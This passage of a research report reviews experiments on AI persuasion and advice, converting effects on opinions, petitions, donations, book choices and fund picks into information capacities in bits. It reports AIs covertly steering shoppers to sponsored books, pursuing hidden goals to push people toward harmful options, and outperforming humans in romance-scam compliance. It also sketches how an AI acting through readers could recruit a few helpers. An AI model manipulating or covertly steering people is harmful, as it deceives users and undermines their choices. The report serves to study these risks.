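The effects were also easy to reverse. People who had heard false claims then talked with a second AI that corrected them. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19 points, ending 6 points below where it had started. We can therefore learn little from experiments with a single persuader about how readers respond when they also hear from an opponent.

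Participants' public statements changed less evenly than their beliefs. In the fourth experiment, people wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that share rose by only about 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance, and Gemini produced no detectable increase. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately find plausible.

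### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with skilled human persuaders in three experiments on political opinions. A fourth experiment measured donations. In the opinion experiments, British participants discussed one of ten policies by text with a partner and did not learn whether it was a person or an AI. The researchers instructed the AI models to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier experiments.

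The researchers tested five groups of human persuaders. The first was ordinary online workers. The second came from the top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third was elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. These debaters chose the policies for all the groups and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. Many of them later returned for coaching, forming the fourth group. The fifth was professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in every group except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000.

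| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so they may not have improved at all. The benefit of coaching looks even smaller in the table, because the table compares the uncoached debaters with the AI's average across all three experiments. Compared with the AI in their own experiment,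 the uncoached debaters trailed by 6.0 points and the coached debaters by 4.1.

The AI led on all ten policies, and no individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average. But these people were working under unfamiliar conditions. They typed to strangers, could not paste in prepared text, and could not begin a message while the other person was writing. These rules might have hurt canvassers, who normally talk to people on their doorsteps, more than debaters.

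### Holding the AI to human speed

The AI's replies also averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers added a version of the AI that wrote at roughly human length and speed. They delayed its replies by an average of 92 seconds and told it how long each message should be. The models often missed this target, so the team adjusted it daily to bring the average close to the debaters', and the final average was 55 words.

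The slower, briefer AI moved opinion by 4.2 points less than the unrestricted one, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 5.5. The estimated difference between its effect and that of the coached debaters was zero, give or take about 1.7 points. Restricting the AI did not shorten the exchanges, which still averaged more than six turns, compared with fewer than five for the coached debaters.

This is good evidence that throughput, the amount of text a persuader can deliver in a given time, gives AI much of its lead. But the researchers changed length and speed together, so either could be responsible. Short messages leave less room for evidence, while long pauses give readers time to lose interest or think of counterarguments. Testing two more versions of the AI, one that wrote long replies slowly and one that wrote short replies immediately, would separate the effects of length and speed.

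Participants' ratings suggest that length mattered. Under the restrictions, people rated the AI's arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower, but rated their enjoyment and how well they felt understood only 6 or 7 points lower. However, people might have rated the arguments lower simply because they were less convinced.

The researchers think the number of claims explains the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness (R² = 0.89). Averaging removes nearly all the differences between individuals, so this figure doesn't measure how well claims explain why one person changed their mind and another did not. The researchers also did not assign the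 number of claims at random, and a persuader who makes many claims may also write more clearly or know more about the subject.

The coached debaters don't fit this explanation well. The reported increase implies that they made between four and five claims per conversation after coaching, yet they were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12. They may have chosen better claims or presented them more effectively. Extra claims also seem to bring diminishing returns. At the earlier rate of 0.30 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2.

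### What extra text adds to capacity

The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and the restricted one about 350, estimated by multiplying words per reply by the average number of turns. The extra text raised the AI's effect from about 9.7 points to 13.8, and the capacity of the choice between persuading and not persuading from 0.019 to 0.037 bits. So more than five times as much text only about doubled the information that reached the reader's opinion. A reader copying out a random password more than five times as long would pass on more than five times as much information.

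The difference arises because the additional text pushed people further in a direction they were already moving, without giving the AI any new outcomes to choose from. Opinions vary so much that even a large push leaves any one person's result uncertain. An observer could tell from a single answer which of two texts a reader had seen, with 95% accuracy, only if the average answers for the two texts were 3.3 standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 30 points, that is 99 points, nearly the whole scale.

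An AI could instead use its throughput to steer several opinions at once. Suppose it can push each opinion equally hard in either direction. If it writes 1,900 words on one policy, it can move opinion by 13.8 points, for a capacity of 0.14 bits. If it writes about 350 words on each of five policies, it can move each opinion by 9.7 points. That gives 0.07 bits per policy, or about 0.36 bits in total, provided that the five opinions move independently and the reader does not lose patience.

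To test this, researchers would have to give the AI many different combinations of goals, such as raising support for one policy while lowering it for another, and see how well they could tell from people's answers which combination it had received. None of these experiments did this, and opinions may not be as independent as the calculation assumes. When Costello and colleagues' AI argued for or against one conspiracy theory, people's belief in theories it had not discussed moved in the same direction.

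## Actions compared with stated opinions

Most of the capacities so far describe stated opinions. If an AI can affect the world only through its readers, their actions matter more than their opinions, and a change of opinion may not lead to action. Several recent experiments therefore recorded signatures, donations and purchases. The conversions into bits and the worked examples are this report's own calculations.

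### Signing a petition

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their first petition experiment in September 2025 and their second in March 2026. The petitions covered causes such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs on farms. Participants rated their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it, talked with an AI, and gave both ratings again. They could then sign the petition and help the organisation in other ways.

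| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directing charity money to the organisation instead of another charity | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Giving away part of their own bonus | +4.9 pp of the bonus | not measured |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

The clicking result is statistically significant only when the petition on child poverty is included. The larger effect on signing in the second experiment is only partly due to new persuasion strategies. A prompt used in both experiments, which told the AI to give facts about the issue, had an effect of about 12 points in the first and 16.2 in the second. The second experiment also used newer AI models and some different petitions.

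The main article doesn't give the control group's signing rate, so the table converts these effects into bits at three possible rates.

| Assumed control rate | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.022 bits | 0.046 bits |
| 20% | 0.015 bits | 0.034 bits |
| 40% | 0.012 bits | 0.028 bits |

A difference of a given size between two rates carries the fewest bits when one rate is as far above 50% as the other is below it. The first effect therefore carries at least 0.012 bits and the second at least 0.028 bits, whatever the control rate was. Chance could have shifted the second effect by about 2.5 percentage points either way, which puts its minimum between 0.021 and 0.036 bits.

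These figures are for the choice between persuading someone and talking about something neutral. The choice among the eight strategies in the second experiment has a much lower capacity, only 0.004 to 0.005 bits, because the best and worst strategies were only 7.5 points apart. Combining all the other strategies raised signing by 23.7 points, asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2, leading them through a series of small commitments by 20.6, and giving facts about the issue by 16.2.

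Even that is probably too high. Each strategy had about 1,000 participants, so luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst of eight equally good strategies. The study's significance test (p = 0.002) shows that the differences were not all luck and implies that about 70% of the variation was real. Shrinking the best and worst results towards the average to remove the rest leaves a gap of about 5 points, or 0.002 bits.

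The capacity in the table is only 0.034 bits because all eight strategies pushed people toward signing, and by similar amounts. If 20% of people sign after a neutral conversation, an AI that could also stop everyone from signing would have a capacity of 0.24 bits, about seven times as much. The experiment didn't test whether AI could dissuade people, so the true value could lie anywhere between these two figures.

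### Opinions and signatures across conditions

Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that the conversations that changed people's opinions most also produced the most signatures. Such a pattern would have let researchers use opinions as a substitute for actions. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 conditions (five AI models with three kinds of instructions each). Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

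There are too few conditions to establish that the two effects are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and from about −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. With eight conditions, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant.

Chance error in the measured effects also makes real correlations look weaker. Each condition in the first experiment had only about 430 people, so its signing rate could easily be off by 2 percentage points. If the true effects also differed by about 2 points, half of the variation in the measured effects would be due to chance, and a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35.

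The same conditions were enough to reveal a strong relationship between learning and opinion change, however. Participants rated how much they had learned from the conversation, and the average rating in each condition correlated with the effect on support for the petition at 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations between learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. In the first experiment, the prompt that told the AI to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the other prompts, but its effect on signing was about the same as theirs. In the second experiment, giving facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

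An exploratory analysis suggests that the people who changed their minds were often not the ones who signed, which a correlation between averages can't show. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. The AI therefore got many of the extra signers to act on a view they already held. Supporters had less room to move up the rating scale, but the researchers concluded that this did not fully explain the pattern.

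### Action that bypasses the measured attitude

The data processing inequality, which earlier set an upper limit based on the AI's words, offers a sharper test of whether the AI affected signing through people's attitudes. Call the choice of conversation X, the attitude A and the decision to sign Y. The information that attitude and signature together give about the conversation can be divided in two ways:

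I(X;A) + I(X;Y|A) = I(X;Y) + I(X;A|Y).

Here I(X;Y|A) is what the signature adds for someone who already knows the attitude. Suppose the conversation affects signing only by changing the attitude, so that two people with the same final attitude are equally likely to sign whichever conversation they had. The signature then adds nothing, and I(X;Y|A) is zero. Since I(X;A|Y) cannot be negative, it follows that

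I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;A).

Under this assumption, the signature could carry no more information about the conversation than the attitude does.

In the second experiment, persuasive conversations raised support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organisation by 0.18. By the formula for rating scales, these effects equal 0.004 and 0.006 bits. Even if the two ratings were independent, their total would be only 0.010 bits, compared with at least 0.028 for the signature. The conversations must therefore have affected signing by some route that the ratings don't capture.

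The gap is much wider for individual strategies. The smallest effect of any strategy on support for the petition was only 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.00007 bits. Yet every strategy increased signing by at least 16.2 percentage points, or 0.019 bits. Chance error in the attitude effect can't explain the difference, because even a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations would carry only 0.002 bits.

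The gap might exist because a seven-point rating is an imperfect record of what someone thinks. For this to explain the whole gap, about 86% of the variation in people's support for the petition would have to be measurement noise. Another possibility is that the conversations changed the spread of opinions as well as the average, which the formula would miss.

It seems more likely that the AI affected something other than the attitude. A person who supports a petition may never get round to signing it, and a conversation about when and how to sign can lead them to do it without changing their opinion. Some participants might also have signed to please a partner who had spent seven minutes discussing it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but under either one, a capacity calculated from opinions isn't an upper limit on the capacity for actions.

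### Donations, and what a yes-or-no record loses

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes a donation experiment in which participants chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A control group talked about a non-political topic. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

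People who talked with the AI gave an extra 21.3% of the bonus compared with the control group (confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), and those who talked with a canvasser gave an extra 6.6% (1.5 to 11.6). These intervals imply that donations within each group had a standard deviation of about 40 pence. The choice between an AI appeal and a neutral conversation therefore carries about 0.05 bits of information about the donation, and the choice between a canvasser's appeal and a neutral conversation carries about 0.005. These figures are rough because donations, which were limited to between £0 and £1, don't follow a normal curve.

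Recording only whether people donated would miss most of the AI's advantage over the canvassers, which came from larger gifts. The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and the average amount given was 14.7 pence higher. Among those who donated, the average gift was 12.9 pence higher. These three differences are consistent with each other if around 85% of people donated. In that case, knowing whether someone donated provides about 0.005 bits of information about whether they talked with the AI or a canvasser, while knowing the amount provides about 0.024 bits.

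Simplifying a record can lose information about the text but never add any, by the data processing inequality. Petition records also lose information, because someone who agreed to sign but then gave up on the petition website was counted the same as someone who refused immediately.

More detailed data also help show how a persuader succeeded. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about. The largest difference, 15 points, was for help with planning when and how to give, although the researchers had told the AI to focus on the impact of donations. The researchers caution that participants who felt convinced may simply have rated everything about their partner more highly.

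### Steering shoppers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked with one of five AI models. In the chats, each search of the catalogue returned five books, and the software chose one of them at random as "sponsored".

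| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Capacity with five possible targets |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | not calculated |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 0.02 bits |
| Chat, AI told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 0.58 bits |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 0.44 bits |
| Chat, AI told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 0.16 bits |

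People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chat did not significantly change how often people picked one, and neither did adding the labels. Telling the AI to persuade people more than doubled the rate compared with an otherwise identical chat.

The last column treats the sponsored book as the input and the shopper's choice as the outcome. It assumes that the shopper sees one list of five books, with each equally likely to be the target. If an AI succeeds 61.2% of the time and the other shoppers spread evenly over the remaining four books, the capacity is

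log₂ 5 − h(0.612) − 0.388 × log₂ 4 = 0.58 bits.

An uneven spread over the other four would give a higher figure, so the calculation is cautious on that point. The choice between telling the AI to persuade and leaving it neutral carries only 0.089 bits, based on rates of 61.2% and 26.8%. With five possible targets, the AI can push people in five directions instead of one.

If the AI is equally good at promoting all five books, a record of only whether each shopper chose the sponsored book contains no information about which book was sponsored, because the success rate is 61.2% for every target. The title of the chosen book, which the researchers also had, carries the full 0.58 bits of information about the target. If the AI could promote any of the 5,495 titles in the catalogue, the upper limit would be log₂ 5,495, or 12.4 bits, though few shoppers would accept a book unrelated to what they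 had asked for.

When the AI promoted books, whether openly or covertly, it praised the sponsored books and criticized the others. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the AI gave more warnings about the alternatives or described them with less enthusiasm. Extra praise for the sponsored book wasn't linked to people choosing it, perhaps because the AI praised nearly every sponsored book. The researchers didn't assign these techniques at random, so something else in the conversations might explain the pattern.

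Few shoppers noticed that the AI was steering them. Of those who talked with the openly persuasive AI, 22% reported any bias, compared with 15% of those whose AI was told to hide its intent.

### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

Salvi and colleagues then offered everyone $1 in exchange for their book. The share who kept the book ranged from 30% to 39% across conditions, and the differences were not significant. The researchers conclude that the AI had created real interest, since people it had steered were no more likely to trade away their book.

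The same result shows that little was at stake. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet nearly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked. When the researchers offered $2 in a pilot study, almost everyone took the money. People may be easy to steer between books because they care so little which one they get.

The effect is smaller when counting only sponsored books that people kept. If shoppers keep sponsored and other books at the same 35% rate, 21.4% of shoppers end up with a sponsored book after persuasion and 9.4% after a neutral chat. The difference falls from 34.4 percentage points to 12.0, and the capacity falls from 0.089 bits to 0.021.

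The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let people decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions. Among people who had used the search page, it fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Even people who had seen the "Sponsored" labels all along became less willing to keep their book, which suggests that many hadn't taken in what the labels meant.

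### Belief and behaviour in three domains

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments that measured both opinions and actions. The 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side, so the results show what the conversation added to a fixed text.

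Everyone then had two chances to act, one of which involved money. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants didn't know that.

| Domain | Beliefs | Action without payment | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | AI changed more | Signing a petition: AI did better | Donating a bonus: no clear difference |
| Finance | AI changed more | Asking to see an adviser: no clear difference | Investing a bonus: AI did better |
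| Health | Mixed | Asking to see an adviser: no clear difference | Paying for a trial supply: no clear difference |

The AI clearly outperformed the cards on only two of the six actions. In the policy experiments, it did so on a free action but not on one that cost money. In finance, it did so on the action that put money at stake but not on the free one, perhaps because people who had become more confident in their investment saw less need for an adviser and more reason to stake their bonus on it. The weak results in health may be partly because the cards worked unusually well there.

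The researchers also compared instructions to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with instructions to pursue the same kind of goal without deceiving anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative technique under the first set and 8.8% under the second. But the researchers detected no difference between the two sets in how often people changed their beliefs or acted. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, although the researchers didn't assign those techniques at random within a conversation. The petition strategies also produced very different text with little or no difference in what people did.

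### From cheap actions to costly ones

Each of these actions required at most a few minutes, a little money or an email address. The evidence is mixed on whether the effects shrink steadily as actions demand more of people. In the petition experiments, the AI had a larger effect on signatures than on donations from people's own money, but the finance results showed the opposite pattern. In the second petition experiment, the AI also had a smaller effect on directing charity money to the organisation than on signing, even though directing the money cost participants nothing.

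The charity, the AI model and the prompt seem to matter as well. In the first petition experiment, the AI raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus, compared with 21.3% in the experiment with canvassers. To isolate the effect of cost, researchers would need to vary the cost of one action while keeping everything else the same. The first petition experiment comes closest, because it randomly varied the bonus from 50p to £4. The AI raised the average gift by 8p across all bonus sizes and by 12p for bonuses of £2 or £4. That 12p is about 4% of the average bonus in those two groups, which is similar to the 4.9% across all sizes. Even a £4 bonus is too small to predict how people would treat their savings.

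A simple model can estimate how much the AI would increase rarer actions if its effect on willingness were as strong as in the petition experiment. Suppose that willingness to act is normally distributed and that people act when their willingness exceeds the threshold for that action. If 20% of the control group signed, a rise to 39.7% means the AI increased willingness by 0.58 standard deviations. The table applies the same increase to actions that fewer people would otherwise take.

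| Would act without persuasion | Would act with it | Increase | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39.7% | 2 times | 0.034 bits |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4 times | 0.007 bits |
| 0.01% | 0.085% | 8.5 times | 0.0002 bits |

The capacity falls sharply as actions become rarer, because the AI can't change what most people do. But in the last row, about 750 more people in a million readers take the action, on top of the 100 who would have taken it anyway. An AI that needs only a few helpers could therefore gain a lot from a channel with almost no capacity per reader. The model's weak point is that it assumes an equal push for every action, when people probably think harder and resist more if they could lose their job or their savings.

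Trust built over several days might lower that resistance. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studies romance-baiting, a scam in which criminals form an emotional bond with someone before asking for money. In a seven-day experiment, participants trusted an AI partner more than a human one, and 46% complied with a request from the AI, compared with 18% for the human operators. Knowing whether the AI or a human made the request therefore provides about 0.067 bits of information about whether a participant complied.

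This yes-or-no figure again leaves out how many different things a trusted partner could ask for. If 46% of people would carry out whichever of 1,000 equally demanding requests they received, and the rest would openly refuse, the channel from request to action would have a capacity of about 4.6 bits per person. The experiment doesn't show that people would comply with such a wide range of requests. To find out, researchers would have to assign many different requests at random and record exactly what each person did.

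Others doubt that results from paid participants carry over to real decisions at all. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as in experiments, its effects should already be visible, because every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to it.

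## Advice that people ask for

People who ask an AI how much to save or which fund to buy want an answer, so they have less reason to resist than people whom an AI is trying to persuade to support a policy. There are also many possible answers, whereas signing a petition is a yes-or-no choice. As before, the conversions into bits and the worked examples are new calculations.

### The weight people give to advice

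Psychologists usually study advice with numbers. A participant estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and can revise their own. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that the participant closes:

w = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

If someone first guesses 400 km, is advised that the answer is 500 km and settles on 440 km, the weight of advice is 40/100, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

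*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way from their first estimate toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Moving halfway, which averages the two estimates, usually improves accuracy when they are independent and of similar quality, so people tend to give advice too little weight.

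Most of these experiments asked students trivial questions. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) asked British family doctors to estimate 23 hypothetical patients' risk of bowel cancer, then showed them the estimates from a real risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave the calculator about as much weight as their own judgement.

A weight can be converted into a capacity if we also know how much people's final answers vary for other reasons. Suppose that

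final = initial + w × (advice − initial) + noise,

where the noise is normally distributed. An AI varies its advice around the person's first estimate with a standard deviation of σₐ, and the noise has a standard deviation of σₙ. For a limited spread of advice, the best mix is also a normal distribution, and Shannon's formula gives

C = ½ log₂(1 + w²σₐ²/σₙ²).

Suppose that in the distance example the advice has a standard deviation of 60 km and the noise has a standard deviation of 20 km. With a weight of 0.4, the advice adds variation with a standard deviation of 24 km to the final answers, so the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 24²/20²) = 0.64 bits. That is about 19 times the 0.034 bits for a persuasive conversation that raises support from 50% to 71%. The table changes only the weight and keeps the standard deviation of the advice at three times that of the noise.

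| Adviser | Weight | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Described as low quality | 0.32 | 0.47 bits |
| Described neutrally | 0.37 | 0.58 bits |
| Example above | 0.40 | 0.64 bits |
| Described as high quality | 0.48 | 0.81 bits |

The three-to-one ratio is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If advice and noise had the same spread, a weight of 0.4 would give only 0.11 bits.

The wide range of possible answers explains little of the 0.64 bits. An AI that gave only two pieces of advice, 60 km above the first estimate or 60 km below it, would have a capacity of 0.61 bits. At this spread, advice carries more information than persuasion mainly because it moves people further relative to the noise. Having more than two possible pieces of advice matters once the spread is larger. With advice ten times as spread out as the noise, the formula gives 2.04 bits, while a choice between two pieces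 of advice can carry at most 1 bit.

The calculation also assumes that the observer knows each person's first estimate. If first estimates varied between people with a standard deviation of 40 km, someone who saw only the final answers would get 0.18 bits of information, less than a third as much.

The average weight people give to advice can hide very different behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites a warning by the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick that people with an average weight of 0.3 may not all be moving 30% of the way towards the advice. Suppose 40% of people adopt the advice completely and the other 60% ignore it. The average weight is again 0.4, and if the observer knows which people adopt the advice, the average capacity is 0.66 bits, almost the same as before. But with advice ten times as spread out as the noise, the capacity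 would be 1.33 bits instead of 2.04, because most people ignore the advice however much the AI varies it.

### Extreme advice and rival advisers

People give less weight to advice that is very far from their own view. The formula does not account for this, so it implies that an AI could increase its capacity without limit by giving more extreme advice. In the distance example, doubling the spread would raise the calculated capacity from 0.64 to 1.38 bits.

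How far this limits the AI depends on whether extreme advice moves people less in total or only less in proportion to its distance from their starting position. Social judgement theory, a theory of attitude change from the 1960s, predicts the first. In its simplest form, advice at distance d produces a shift of d − d², on a scale where people ignore advice at a distance of 1. The shift is largest at a distance of one half, and advice further away than that would move people less.

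*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) tested this in six experiments that measured distance continuously, instead of sorting it into a few broad categories as earlier researchers had. People gave less weight to advice that was very far from their initial estimate, and also to advice that was very close, which they often treated as agreement. But they still moved their estimates further as the distance grew, possibly at a declining rate. If the shift grew with the square root of distance, doubling the spread of advice in the example would raise the capacity to about 0.98 bits. More extreme advice would therefore still increase the AI's capacity, but by less than the simple formula predicts.

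The doctors in Pálfi and colleagues' study did not give the calculator much less weight when it disagreed with them. In an earlier study of 15 doctors, the experienced ones said they ignored the algorithm in such cases, so what people say about resisting advice may be a poor guide to what they do.

An adviser who knows that people move only part of the way toward advice can compensate by exaggerating. If someone gives the advice a weight of 0.4, the adviser can move them from 400 km to 440 km by recommending 500 km. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) derives this kind of correction for an adviser whose client may also consult a personal AI assistant. The adviser should exaggerate in the opposite direction from the assistant's predictable recommendation. A single recommendation can't be right both for clients who consult the assistant and for those who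 don't, so the adviser has the least control when the client's use of the assistant is uncertain.

In one experiment, 69 participants made forecasts for a fictional city. Those who saw recommendations from two AI sources kept about a third of the weight on their own first estimate. If each source received another third, and the advice was again three times as spread out as the noise, one source would have a capacity of 0.5 bits, assuming the observer knew what the other had recommended. A company that controlled both sources and made them agree would have 1.16 bits, so a second opinion is a weak safeguard if it comes from the same model as the first.

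### Following advice and being influenced by it

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of personal advice described here. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited 2,302 British adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests.

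Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. The AI also offered suggestions in the control group's conversations about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. People did not seem more cautious when more was at stake. They reported following more than 60% of the advice that an automated rater had classed as high-stakes, and 62% of people with the most severe problems said they had followed the AI's advice.

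But the advice made no lasting difference to well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, who had discussed a hobby, but this difference was gone by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported larger improvements, but this was equally true in the control group. People who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

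People may often follow an AI's advice without being much influenced by it. For example, someone who tells an AI that they want to get fit might start running after it suggests that, but they may have already been planning to. To measure influence, researchers need to know what the same people would have done if the AI had given different advice.

The same 75% figure can reflect very different capacities. If the AI always endorses what people were about to do, and 75% of them do it, its advice may have had no effect. If the AI instead picks one of eight equally demanding actions at random, and 75% of people carry out that action while the rest do nothing, the channel carries 0.75 × log₂ 8, or 2.25 bits.

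Luettgau and colleagues varied whether the AI gave actionable or general advice, whether its instructions emphasized safety, and whether it had personal information about the participant. Only personal information clearly mattered, raising the share of participants who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. That difference converts to 0.0016 bits, but it measures how personal information affects compliance. The study did not randomize which action the AI recommended, so the amount of control that the advice gave the AI could be much larger or smaller.

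One finding suggests that the advice had some influence. People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, and they are less likely to have already been planning to do what such advice suggested. This is only a correlation, and participants reported their own behaviour, so some may have answered to please the researchers.

Even the weight of advice, which takes a person's first estimate into account, can count a change as influence when the advice didn't cause it. Someone who first estimates a distance at 400 km and then moves towards an adviser's 500 km might have raised the estimate anyway after a second thought, especially if the true distance is 500 km. The measure is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes.

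### Experiments that assign the advice

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) randomized the content of the advice. Participants decided how much of a fictional income to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged a lower fee on each purchase, and the other charged a lower fee at the end. For any given investment, one fund paid more however the market moved, but it was hard to tell which. Participants' real payment depended on the result.

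Some investors chose a fund without advice, and 63.7% of them picked the better one. Others first talked with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote a randomly chosen fund. In a second version, the chatbot belonged to the participant's "bank", and participants knew that another person, playing the bank, might earn a bonus from their choice. In a third, the adviser was another participant, who earned a commission for a successful recommendation. Each version had about 600 investors.

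| Adviser | Chose better fund when adviser promoted it | Chose better fund when adviser promoted the other | Gap | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 pp | 0.23 bits |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 pp | 0.25 bits |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 pp | 0.08 bits |

Given sampling error, the first capacity is between about 0.17 and 0.29 bits. If the researchers had compared only good advice with no advice, they would have estimated the same chatbot's capacity at 0.056 bits, a quarter of the two-sided figure.

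The results also show that people can follow advice without being influenced by it. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 87.2% of people followed its advice, and when it promoted the worse one, 65.6% did. The average, about 76%, is almost the same as the rate Luettgau and colleagues found for personal advice. But nearly two-thirds of people chose the better fund without any advice, so most of those who followed the good recommendation would probably have made the same choice anyway. Changing which fund the chatbot promoted moved the share of people choosing the better fund by 52.8 percentage points, from 34.4% to 87.2%.

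With two options, this gap equals the sum of the rates at which people follow each recommendation, minus 100%. Here it is 87.2 + 65.6 − 100, or 52.8 percentage points. If the advice had no effect, the two rates would add up to 100%. For example, if 90% of people already preferred one option, 90% would follow a recommendation for it and 10% would follow a recommendation for the other. A researcher who observes only the 90% can't tell this case from one in which people follow whatever the AI recommends 90% of the time.

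Participants were no more resistant to the bank's chatbot, much as labels had not protected shoppers from sponsored recommendations. However, they knew only that the bank had an interest, not which fund it wanted them to buy, so they could not simply correct for its bias. The comparison between chatbots and people is less reliable than that between the two directions of advice, because Greubel and colleagues ran the different versions on different days. Participants also earned only small amounts, £4.46 on average including a fixed fee.

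An AI can also influence choices among more than two options. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions with one good option and three harmful ones. The financial decisions included which fitness tracker to buy, and the emotional ones included how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Participants rated the options, talked with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

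One version of the AI was meant to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering the person towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation techniques from the psychological literature. In the emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second version and 12.8% with the helpful one, a difference of 0.082 bits. For the financial decisions, the paper's abstract reports 62.3% and 35.8% (0.051 bits), but its results section reports 61.4% and 28.3% (0.081 bits).

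Giving the AI a list of psychological techniques made no clear difference to how often people switched, so an AI with a hidden goal didn't need those instructions to be effective. Most participants found the manipulative versions helpful, including 86.8% of those who made financial decisions with the second version, so users' satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the AI was manipulating them.

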